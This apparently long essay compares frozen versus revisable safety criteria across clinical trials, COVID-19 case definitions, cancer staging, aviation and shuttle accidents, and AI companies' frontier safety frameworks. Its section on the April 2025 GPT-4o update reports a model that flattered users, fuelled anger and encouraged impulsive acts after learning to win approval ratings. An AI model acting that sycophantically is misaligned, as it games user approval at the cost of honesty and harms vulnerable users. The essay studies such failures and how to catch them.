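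The editors' replies are informative because all five journals appeared on CONSORT's list of endorsers. *Annals* wrote that outcomes chosen in advance can be "suboptimal or wrong" and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a fair reason to allow changes, which CONSORT already does, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the report. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. It also said it lacked space for all the secondary outcomes, although its 22 trials included 63 undeclared new ones. *JAMA* suggested that errors in a register were more a matter for the people who oversee it.

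An AI company that has published its frozen rules could drift from them in the same way if its own staff write the weekly report and nobody compares the report with the rules. The health company from the earlier sections could make that comparison quick by listing every frozen measure in each report, in the original order, even when there is nothing to report. It would also need a single authoritative copy of the rules. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes in two registers and a protocol, all from the same period.

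### A case definition that kept widening

Trial investigators usually know what they are counting, but in January 2020 officials in China had to define cases of a disease that doctors had first seen a few weeks earlier. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* that the National Health Commission issued seven versions of its definition in seven weeks. They estimated how much three of the changes increased the share of infections counted as confirmed cases.

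| Version | From | Main change | Share counted, relative to previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 January | Required a link to Wuhan, four signs of viral pneumonia and genome sequencing | – |
| 2 | 18 January | Dropped failed antibiotic treatment as a requirement and accepted a PCR test | 7.1 times |
| 4 | 27 January | Accepted links to other affected areas and two of three clinical signs | 2.8 times |
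| 5 | 4 February | In Hubei province, accepted a chest scan in place of a laboratory test | 4.2 times |

Version 3 changed only the classification of severe cases, and the available data ended too early to measure the effects of versions 6 and 7. Multiplied together, the three estimates imply that an infection was about 83 times as likely to count under version 5 as under version 1.

By 20 February, China had confirmed 55,508 cases. Tsang and colleagues estimate that it would have confirmed 232,000 (95% interval 161,000 to 359,000) if version 5 had applied from the start and laboratories had been able to test everyone who qualified. The gap was proportionally widest at the beginning. Of the people who had fallen ill by 1 January, only 114 were confirmed, while about 11,000 in Wuhan would have met version 5, according to the model.

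These figures depend heavily on the model. It assumes that infections grew at a steady rate in each region until the lockdowns of 23 January and at a different steady rate afterwards, and it attributes any jump near a change of definition to the new definition. A burst of real growth or a new testing laboratory in the same week could produce the same jump. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19* found a surge when Hubei adopted version 5 on 12 February, but no abrupt changes in the daily reports around the release of the other revisions, which it judged relatively minor. Some of the disagreement over the early versions may arise because Tsang and colleagues sorted cases by the day symptoms began, which spreads a jump over earlier days.

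The overall correction is less controversial. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to changing case definitions of COVID-19 in China*, Chris Dye of Oxford called a fourfold adjustment neither surprising nor unreasonable. He added that China would still have had far fewer cases per person than Britain, so he still concluded that its control measures had worked.

### How a new definition bends the curve

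Changing the definition of a case can distort an epidemic's apparent speed as well as its apparent size. In this invented example, officials widen the definition at the start of week 3 and again at the start of week 4.

| Week | New infections | Share counted | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 30% | 1,200 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 |

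Between weeks 2 and 3, infections double but reports rise sixfold. In week 4, reports rise by a quarter even though infections fall by a quarter, so anyone watching the reports would think the control measures had failed.

Tsang and colleagues found a distortion of this kind in the real data. Before the lockdown, cases in Wuhan seemed to double every 4.5 days, but after adjusting for the changes in definition, the estimate was 8.7 days. The adjustment also lowered the estimate of how many people each patient infected at the start of the outbreak, from 2.8–3.5 to 1.8–2.0.

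The first two weeks of the example show the case for freezing a definition. A narrow definition can track a trend accurately if it misses the same proportion of infections every week. Officials miss nine infections in ten, but they still get the doubling time right because the constant share cancels out when they divide one week's count by the next.

China's first COVID-19 case definition required a link to Wuhan, which a shrinking share of patients had as the virus spread to other cities. Had this definition stayed in use, it would have undercounted cases by more each week and made the epidemic seem to grow more slowly than it did. By the model's figures, only about 2,800 cases would have been confirmed by 20 February.

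The health company has the same two problems. A definition that leaves out omissions may still show whether the assistant is improving, provided omissions remain a steady share of severe errors. But the pause rule depends on the absolute rate, with a threshold of 5 cases per 10,000, so an undercount could keep the assistant running even if the trend were accurate.

### Tests that could find only travellers

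In the United States, the criteria determined who got a test as well as who counted as a case. Until 27 February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave priority to people who had travelled to an affected area or met a known patient (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020, *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*). Doctors did not routinely test other people with respiratory illness. This made it difficult to find infected people with no such travel or contact, the only patients who could have shown that the criteria were out of date. By 23 February, health agencies had detected 14 cases, all related to travel from China (Jorden, Rudman and colleagues, 2020, *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States*). This record was weak evidence against local spread, because tests restricted to travellers and their contacts would have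 produced much the same record if the virus was spreading locally.

The first recognised exception was a woman who went to a California hospital on 15 February and soon needed a ventilator. Staff did not suspect COVID-19, because she had neither travelled nor met anyone with symptoms. Heinzerling, Stuckey and colleagues (2020), in *Transmission of COVID-19 to Health Care Personnel During Exposures*, traced 121 staff there whom she could have infected, three of whom later tested positive. The hospital transferred her to a larger one in Sacramento, where an infection team requested a test on her seventh day in hospital. Crabtree and Cohen (2020), in *The role of multidisciplinary infection prevention teams in identifying community transmission*, recount that officials first refused because she did not meet the criteria, but the CDC agreed two days later. Her positive result led the CDC to revise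 its criteria.

By then the virus had been spreading for weeks. Bedford and colleagues compared the genomes of 455 samples of it from Washington state. The virus picks up about two mutations a month, so the number of differences between samples shows roughly how long ago they shared an ancestor. Most of the samples descended from a single virus from around 2 February. The researchers conclude that the virus had circulated in the Seattle area for three to six weeks before anyone found it in a person who had not travelled.

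Stored samples from the Seattle Flu Study give a partial estimate of how much sooner broader criteria would have caught the new virus. The study had been collecting specimens from people with respiratory illness and later tested them for the virus. All 5,270 specimens from 1 January to 20 February were negative. The first positive one dated from 21 February, a week before the first detection in the region. Testing everyone in the study as they came in would therefore have detected the virus about a week sooner. Before then it was too rare to detect this way, since 5,270 negatives imply that fewer than about 1 in 1,750 such patients had it.

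A rule that allowed testing for severe, unexplained illness might have worked better. Jorden and colleagues describe a woman in Santa Clara County, California, who had not travelled abroad in the weeks before she died on 6 February. The CDC later found the virus in her tissue. A test at the time could have revealed local spread almost three weeks before the Sacramento result. Kaplow's argument supports using this kind of general standard for rare events. The CDC adopted a version of it on 28 February, when it extended testing to patients hospitalised with severe respiratory illness and no other diagnosis.

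The new criteria still missed people. A man in his forties entered an Atlanta hospital with a fever on 2 March, and a scan showed patches in his lungs. He did not qualify for a test because he had not travelled and was not ill enough. Dantes, Jones and Neujahr (2021) report in *Delayed recognition of community transmission of COVID-19 resulting in healthcare worker infections* that three of the four staff at a procedure to examine his lungs caught the virus. They blame both the restrictive criteria and the shortage of tests outside public laboratories.

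That shortage makes it hard to know how much delay the definition itself caused, because flexible criteria would also have had to ration the scarce resource. In *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* (2020), the CDC's Anne Schuchat discusses many causes of the outbreak's growth, including the virus's arrival in the middle of the flu season and its spread through people without symptoms. She says that nobody can measure how much each cause contributed.

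One remedy is to search separately for cases that the main criteria miss, without loosening those criteria. *Rapid Sentinel Surveillance for COVID-19* (Zwald, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate search that Santa Clara County began after finding its first case of probable local spread, to learn how common the virus was. At four urgent-care centres, 11% of patients with respiratory symptoms and a negative flu test had the virus. If the health company's clinicians read only the conversations its judge flags, problems that no definition covers will appear not to exist. The company could also have clinicians read a small random sample of conversations the judge passed, without using the frozen definitions, and let any reviewer refer a puzzling case that fits none of them.

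### Every class improves and no patient does

Wider testing also changes how serious a disease appears. Among the first 200 confirmed patients in Santa Clara County, the share who went to hospital fell over time as officials tested more kinds of people, according to *Epidemiologic Findings from Case Investigations and Contact Tracing for First 200 Cases*. That share could have fallen even if the virus remained just as dangerous, because the count had come to include milder cases.

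A stranger effect appears when patients move between severity classes. Suppose doctors classify three cancer patients as early-stage and two as late-stage. A better scanner then finds small tumours elsewhere in one of the early-stage patients, so doctors reclassify that patient as late-stage. The treatment stays the same, and everyone lives as long as before.

| | Early-stage survival (years) | Average | Late-stage survival (years) | Average | Average of all five |
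|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 10, 8, 3 | 7 | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| New scanner | 10, 8 | 9 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 4.8 |

Average survival rises in both stages because the patient who moved was the worst off in the early group but is the best off in the late group. Alvan Feinstein and colleagues described this in 1985 and called it stage migration. It is also called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American humorist's joke, retold in *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*, that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

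In this example, doctors looked harder but the definitions of "early" and "late" stayed the same, so fixing the definitions in advance would not have prevented the effect. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* makes this point about a quality measure for lung cancer surgery that rewards thorough examination of the lymph nodes. More thorough examination moves patients into later stages and makes survival within each stage look better, which then seems to justify the measure.

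Suppose five of the health company's users delay seeing a doctor because of bad advice. Three moderate cases involve delays of 1, 2 and 6 days, and two severe cases involve delays of 10 and 14. If better-trained reviewers move the 6-day case into the severe class, the number of severe cases rises from two to three, which counts towards a pause. But the average delay falls from 3 days to 1.5 among moderate cases and from 12 to 10 among severe ones, so a manager who looked at the averages would report progress in both classes.

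Moving cases between classes, called stage migration in cancer studies, can make results look better within each class, but it cannot change the average over all cases. In *Will Rogers revisited*, a study of 3,592 people with colorectal cancer, patients tended to live longer when pathologists had examined more lymph nodes. This was also true when all stages were combined, so the researchers had to consider explanations besides stage migration.

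It also helps to record the measurement used to assign each class. *Impact of tumour size on axillary involvement and distant dissemination* compares two groups of breast cancer patients from different periods by the risk that their cancer would spread. The risks differed by 29% when the researchers adjusted only for whether a tumour was above or below 3 cm, and by 9%, which could have been chance, when they adjusted for its actual size. For the health company, this means recording the length of a delay or the size of a wrong dose as well as the severity level.

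Severity classes are sometimes worth revising even though revision makes results harder to compare. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* found that switching to a new staging system changed the stage of 11.9% of patients and artificially shifted survival in the early stages. But the new stages also predicted how patients would fare better than the old ones did.

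### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug trials suit fixed definitions unusually well. Patients take the same drug throughout, the trial ends, and a comparison group experiences the same changes in ordinary care. The main outcome is often death or a heart attack, which leaves much less room for interpretation than "severe harm" from a conversation. A deployed AI assistant may change every few weeks, and its users keep finding new things to ask it. The company also has no comparison group unless it keeps an older version running alongside the new one.

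A company can create similar conditions for a single decision. Before releasing an update, the health company could name severe errors as the primary outcome and send half of all questions about drug doses to the new version for two weeks. At the rates in the opening example, each version would answer about 100,000 such questions, and the old one would make about 220 severe errors. If the judge were reliable, a halving of that error rate would be easy to detect.

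Such a test is weak evidence about the following year, when users may ask about a drug that did not exist during the trial. During that year the company is more like a health agency tracking an outbreak. Tsang and colleagues had to use a model to estimate how many cases version 5 would have counted in early January, because nobody could go back and examine the patients. A company that has permission to keep its conversations can score the old ones again under a new definition, so correcting a bad definition should be much easier for it than it was for China.

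Outbreak records, however, are a poor guide to how people game definitions. The virus spread the same way whichever definition was in force, whereas engineers can train an assistant to satisfy the definition they expect the company to use. Clinical trials are a better guide because investigators want their treatments to succeed. Goldacre and colleagues found undisclosed changes in 58 of 67 trials, even though there were public registers and journals were supposed to check. A company that keeps its frozen rules in an internal document has no public register or journal to check them.

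## Accidents and product failures that the agreed criteria missed or excused

Trial registers can show how often investigators depart from their criteria, but rarely why. Accident inquiries can recover the memos, test results and meetings behind a single decision. In the three cases here, OpenAI had no test for the failure that occurred, Boeing kept a severity rating after the hazard had grown, and NASA relaxed its own standard flight by flight.

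### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them to excess. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. Automated tests covered skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and a separate set for the most advanced models covered severe risks such as bioweapons. Expert staff also chatted with the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and a small share of users tried it in a comparison with the old version.

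None of these checks tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had already told its models "don't be sycophantic" in the Model Spec, its public statement of how they should behave (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025).

The automated results were generally good and trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore an earlier version.

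Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the updated model validated users too readily. According to three employees, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the company had identified the failure and lacked only a measurement of it.

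Neither account suggests that OpenAI had frozen its list of tests, so the episode is poor evidence against freezing. The list lacked a test for sycophancy, but OpenAI could have added one at any time, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI could also have delayed the launch on the testers' word alone, but it chose to go ahead. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's report, thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user trials over the testers' vibe checks.

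The user trial was also badly suited to finding this failure. OpenAI had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial counted the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in it. This is another case of Goodhart's law, and more trials of the same kind would not have helped.

The restored version had a milder form of the same problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a March update to keep its gains in maths, science and coding, although the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described that update as too sycophantic. They report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for harm that continued through the spring and summer. The company's investigators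 were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

### Letting an impression block a launch

OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It will act on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. This could catch failures that nobody has listed, but people's impressions are inconsistent. The Duke researchers who rated the same idea twice, three weeks apart, often changed their scores by two points out of ten.

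Suppose ten testers try each update. Each tester independently has a 10% chance of disliking a sound update and a 50% chance of disliking a harmful one.

| Objections needed to block | Sound updates blocked | Harmful updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 7% | 94.5% |

If one objection is enough to block an update, the company blocks two-thirds of sound updates. If it requires three, it blocks far fewer sound updates and still stops most of the harmful ones. The company can fix the required number in advance without limiting what testers may object to. Otherwise, managers who want to launch can always decide that there were too few objections.

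Testers influence one another, especially if they share a Slack channel, so the company should collect their verdicts before they talk. It should also let a tester's unease block an update that passed every test, but not let a tester's enthusiasm override a failed test. Otherwise managers would gain a new way to excuse a bad result.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had neither disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on a release nor arranged for independent verification of its fixes.

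### A hazard that outgrew its rating

Boeing listed the failure that brought down two 737 MAX aircraft, but rated its severity too low. The failure involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger it repeatedly.

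US aircraft certification rates failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". This level covers failures that could reduce control of the aircraft or increase the crew's workload.

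Boeing based the rating on four assumptions about pilots:

- they would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the usual way;
- they would not need exceptional skill or strength;
- they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls;
- they would follow the procedures they had memorised.

Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The company also tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots had only the stabiliser's movement to deal with. The crews in the accidents had to deal at the same time with a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude.

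During development, Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. According to the NTSB, pilots repeated the evaluation in a motion simulator after a revision in March 2016, and Boeing concluded that the rating had not changed. However, none of the tests behind the rating included the sensor failure and its alerts, so repeating them could not show whether the assumptions about pilots were sound.

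Indonesia's final accident report, which *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures* quotes, found that Boeing did not update the safety assessment for the FAA in time, so the regulator could not reassess the change. Courthouse News reports that FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but certification engineers told the US transport department's inspector general that they had not known about it. Boeing repeated its evaluation, but this was not a proper reassessment.

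A change in the aircraft also weakened an old assumption. On earlier Boeing models, pilots could stop a runaway stabiliser by moving the control column alone. With an MCAS malfunction on the MAX, they also had to use the trim switches within the same three seconds. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a blog post that quotes an international review panel on this point, argues that Boeing should have raised the rating to "hazardous". The Indonesian report, as AirInsight quotes it, says that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. A higher rating might have exposed more of the problem, because it would have required the analysis most likely to show that "major" was too low.

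On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA told airlines to add details of the malfunction to the flight manual and to emphasise the use of the switches that cut power to the stabiliser.

The FAA continued to rely on pilots to react quickly, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the chairman of the House transportation committee said the agency had concluded that 99 crews out of 100 could react within 10 seconds. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Flight data suggest that its crew did use the cutout switches, but the nose-down force remained so strong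 that they had to keep pulling on the column, and they later appear to have switched the power back on.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and still had a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. Closer adherence to the rules would therefore not have prevented the misunderstanding.

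The health company could make the same mistake with a severity threshold. It might rate a wrong dose as moderate because a pharmacist will probably notice it, and then let the assistant order refills without a pharmacist's review. The definition would not have changed, but the reason for the rating would be gone. The company should therefore record the assumptions behind each rating and reconsider the rating when one of them no longer holds.

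### Seal damage that became acceptable

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, both increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

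| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches burned from one ring | Not raised at the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Burns on two rings | Up to 0.090 inches accepted |
| January 1985 | Gas passed a first ring and heated the second | "Acceptable risk" |
| April 1985 | First ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; second ring burned | Launch constraint, then waived for each flight |

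Engineers had technical arguments for some of these decisions. After the 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, assuming that the first ring would seal. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. The 1985 damage was almost twice the calculated maximum.

NASA and Thiokol blamed a leak check that had used too little pressure to reveal a bad seal, and they proposed to raise the pressure. But the check blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. As NASA increased the pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with problems in those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

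NASA adopted a stricter classification for the space shuttle's booster joints in December 1982, when it stopped counting the second O-ring as a reliable backup. The joints then no longer met NASA's requirement that such a system be able to survive a failure, so NASA approved a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

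Reinterpretation weakened the launch constraint of July 1985. Under NASA's written definition, a constraint lasted until someone resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager who imposed the constraint, told the commission that it required staff to present the latest data before each flight and show that the damage was within their experience. Every accepted flight added to that experience, so as the damage got worse, the test allowed more of it.

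Senior officials saw little of this. An 18-page analysis of the January 1985 seal damage was cut to a one-page chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the review's records show no warning about cold weather. The night before Challenger's last flight, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them. The commission found that those who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation. On 28 January 1986, with the joints at about 31°F, a seal in the right booster failed and all seven astronauts died.

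### Gradual acceptance or pressure from above

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that NASA's managers investigated each unexpected result, found a reason to accept it and treated that decision as the starting point for the next one. In her account, they did not knowingly gamble with lives or break the rules. Official procedure included waivers, so the standard could loosen while people followed the rules.

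The commission concluded, more harshly, that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". The laboratory tests partly support Vaughan, since they show that people looked for technical reasons to fly and did not rely on luck alone.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's focus on culture understates the role of power. Parts of the commission's record support him. An engineer at NASA's Marshall centre had called an unchanged joint design "unacceptable" in 1977. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives. That December, his colleague Brian Russell wrote to Thiokol's project director asking that the seal problem be closed, although a team was still trying to solve it. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do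 it," and said the request had come from Marshall's director of engineering.

These people had not come to see the damage as normal. But Thiokol had repeatedly told NASA over the years that the shuttle was safe to fly, so when its engineers objected in January 1986, they had to argue against their own company's assurances.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If standards slip without anyone noticing, it helps to compare each result with the original expectation as well as with the previous result. If managers override people who have noticed, that comparison will do little unless someone who is not responsible for the schedule can enforce it. NASA had neither safeguard the night before the launch. According to the commission, nobody invited a safety representative to that night's teleconference with Thiokol.

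### What a strict freeze would have done

| Case | Criterion in force | Warning before the decision | Effect of keeping strictly to the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No test for sycophancy | Testers felt the model was off | None |
| 737 MAX | Malfunction rated "major" | Limit on stabiliser movement more than quadrupled | The mistake would have remained |
| Challenger | No launch until the seal problem was under control | Damage exceeded the calculated maximum | The shuttle would have stayed grounded |

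Only the Challenger case clearly supports a freeze. Freezing OpenAI's tests would have made no difference, because none of them measured the failure. A rule requiring a test for every principle in the Model Spec before launch would have helped, because it would have forced the company to turn a stated aim into a definition. Boeing needed a rule requiring it to re-examine its assumptions whenever the system changed. Without one, a freeze would have preserved the outdated rating.

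Even at NASA, a binding constraint would have been hard to defend at the time. Before stopping Challenger, it would have grounded six flights that returned safely. Those returns were weak evidence that the constraint was a false alarm. If every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, six in a row would still return safely 53% of the time. An organisation that enforces a rule against rare disasters will usually seem too cautious in hindsight, which is a good reason to decide beforehand how much evidence would justify relaxing the rule.

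### What accident reports leave out

On the night before the Challenger launch, managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. They had left out the flights without damage, so these data could not have shown whether damage was more common in the cold. When the commission included those flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. This figure overstates the evidence, because the commission chose its temperature cutoff after seeing the data and because nozzle joints had often been damaged in warm weather too.

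Judging criteria only by accidents is a mistake, because accident reports leave out false alarms. Suppose a company releases 1,000 updates, five of them harmful, and testers object to four of the harmful updates and 96 of the harmless ones. Reports on the five failures would show that testers had usually given a warning, and readers might conclude that the company should always listen to testers. The company's full records would show that 96 of the 100 warnings were about harmless updates.

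Hindsight also makes the important warning stand out from the others. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, says the commission found that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. Yet the official who signed the 1983 waiver told the commission that people in the programme had considered the boosters one of their smallest worries. He had an interest in saying so, as OpenAI did when it explained its own mistake, but investigators who know the outcome can easily underestimate how many other problems needed attention at the time.

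These reports also don't count the times when a fixed rule worked. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft, and Satcom Guru says the older approach to stabiliser failures had worked since the 707, some 60 years earlier. Flights on which such rules worked rarely appear in accident investigations. The NTSB does describe one crew who had the same sensor fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely, but investigators examined that flight because the aircraft crashed on its next flight, Lion Air 610.

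## How AI companies have set and revised their danger thresholds

The public learned how Boeing and NASA had applied their safety criteria only from the inquiries after the crashes, but some AI companies publish their criteria in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines twelve companies that published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These frameworks name dangerous abilities that future models might have and set safeguards for them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies also set conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policies themselves. A company can therefore change a threshold as its models approach it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened earlier promises.

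### Testing for ability before anyone is hurt

The health company in the earlier sections could count severe errors and pause after too many. That method would not work for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because the first case might kill thousands of people. The frameworks therefore set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which developers can test before release.

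OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which the company called a "living document", rated models as low, medium, high or critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only the top two levels and tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves AI itself. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards even during development.

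OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended, real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

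Before releasing a model the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests on it, having set in advance the scores that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for a deeper investigation, such as testing by outside experts. The group bases its finding on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not just the test scores. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

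The framework does not publish the marks, and most of its thresholds rely on words such as "many" and "meaningful". In cybersecurity, for instance, people could disagree in good faith about whether a model that broke into 3 of 10 well-defended systems had broken into "many", and a company eager to release the model would have a reason to say it had not. The thresholds for AI self-improvement are a partial exception. A model is Critical in that category if, for example, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

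*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria to assess how much the twelve frameworks commit companies to. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, and adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This kind of review assesses written promises, but it can't show how firmly a company holds to them, which becomes clear only when a promise becomes expensive to keep or the company rewrites it.

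### Persuasion leaves the list

OpenAI's 2023 framework also tracked persuasion, and rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The 2025 version dropped the category. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

The new version tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must be measurable and plausibly lead to harm. That harm must be severe, impossible to cause without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It argued that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It would address persuasion through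 rules on political uses of its products and by investigating misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but does not think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. The framework also lists abilities that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, and thezvi cites a recommendation to put persuasion at least on that list. OpenAI had put nuclear and radiological risks there, so it could have done the same with persuasion.

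OpenAI published the five conditions and the decision to drop persuasion in the same document, so readers cannot tell whether the company chose the conditions before finding that persuasion failed them. The bar for severe harm is also very high. Ten days after the revision, OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Harm to individual users from that kind of flattery would fall far below the bar.

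To comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI partly restored the category a year later. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so an incident with 60 deaths would count as severe under it but not under the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI set no levels for manipulation, so it cannot delay a launch in the way the other categories can. The company called its approach "exploratory" and preferred to monitor for misuse after release.

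The revision also tightened some rules. AI self-improvement became a category of its own, and the framework now gives much more space to the danger of a model acting against its developers' intentions while they use it internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from the time, calls this much better than the old text but concludes that the new version "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

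The removal of the low and medium levels is easier to defend. OpenAI said these levels had played no part in its decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi concedes that they could be called non-functional but argues that they helped people compare models that were not yet dangerous. Removing them changed no launch rule, but outsiders lost a way to see a model approaching High.

### An exception for less careful rivals

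Another new clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Such a clause has a sensible rationale. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest users and prevent little harm. Setting the conditions in advance is also better than improvising an exception under pressure. The duty to announce an exception works like the penalty for breaking a commitment in Lohmann's model.

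The clause could still lower standards across the industry. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model that stops only 40%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and remain more protective than the rival. Each additional company that relaxed its safeguards would add less to the overall risk, because dangerous help would already be easier to get. The conditions would prevent any one company from dropping to the level of the least careful developer, but several could end up only slightly more protective.

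When OpenAI wrote the clause, it reported that its models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that it was close to having systems that could. Two months later, its models were approaching the High level in biology. OpenAI therefore changed the rule before it applied, but when the company could see that it would apply soon.

### A dispute over one row of the text

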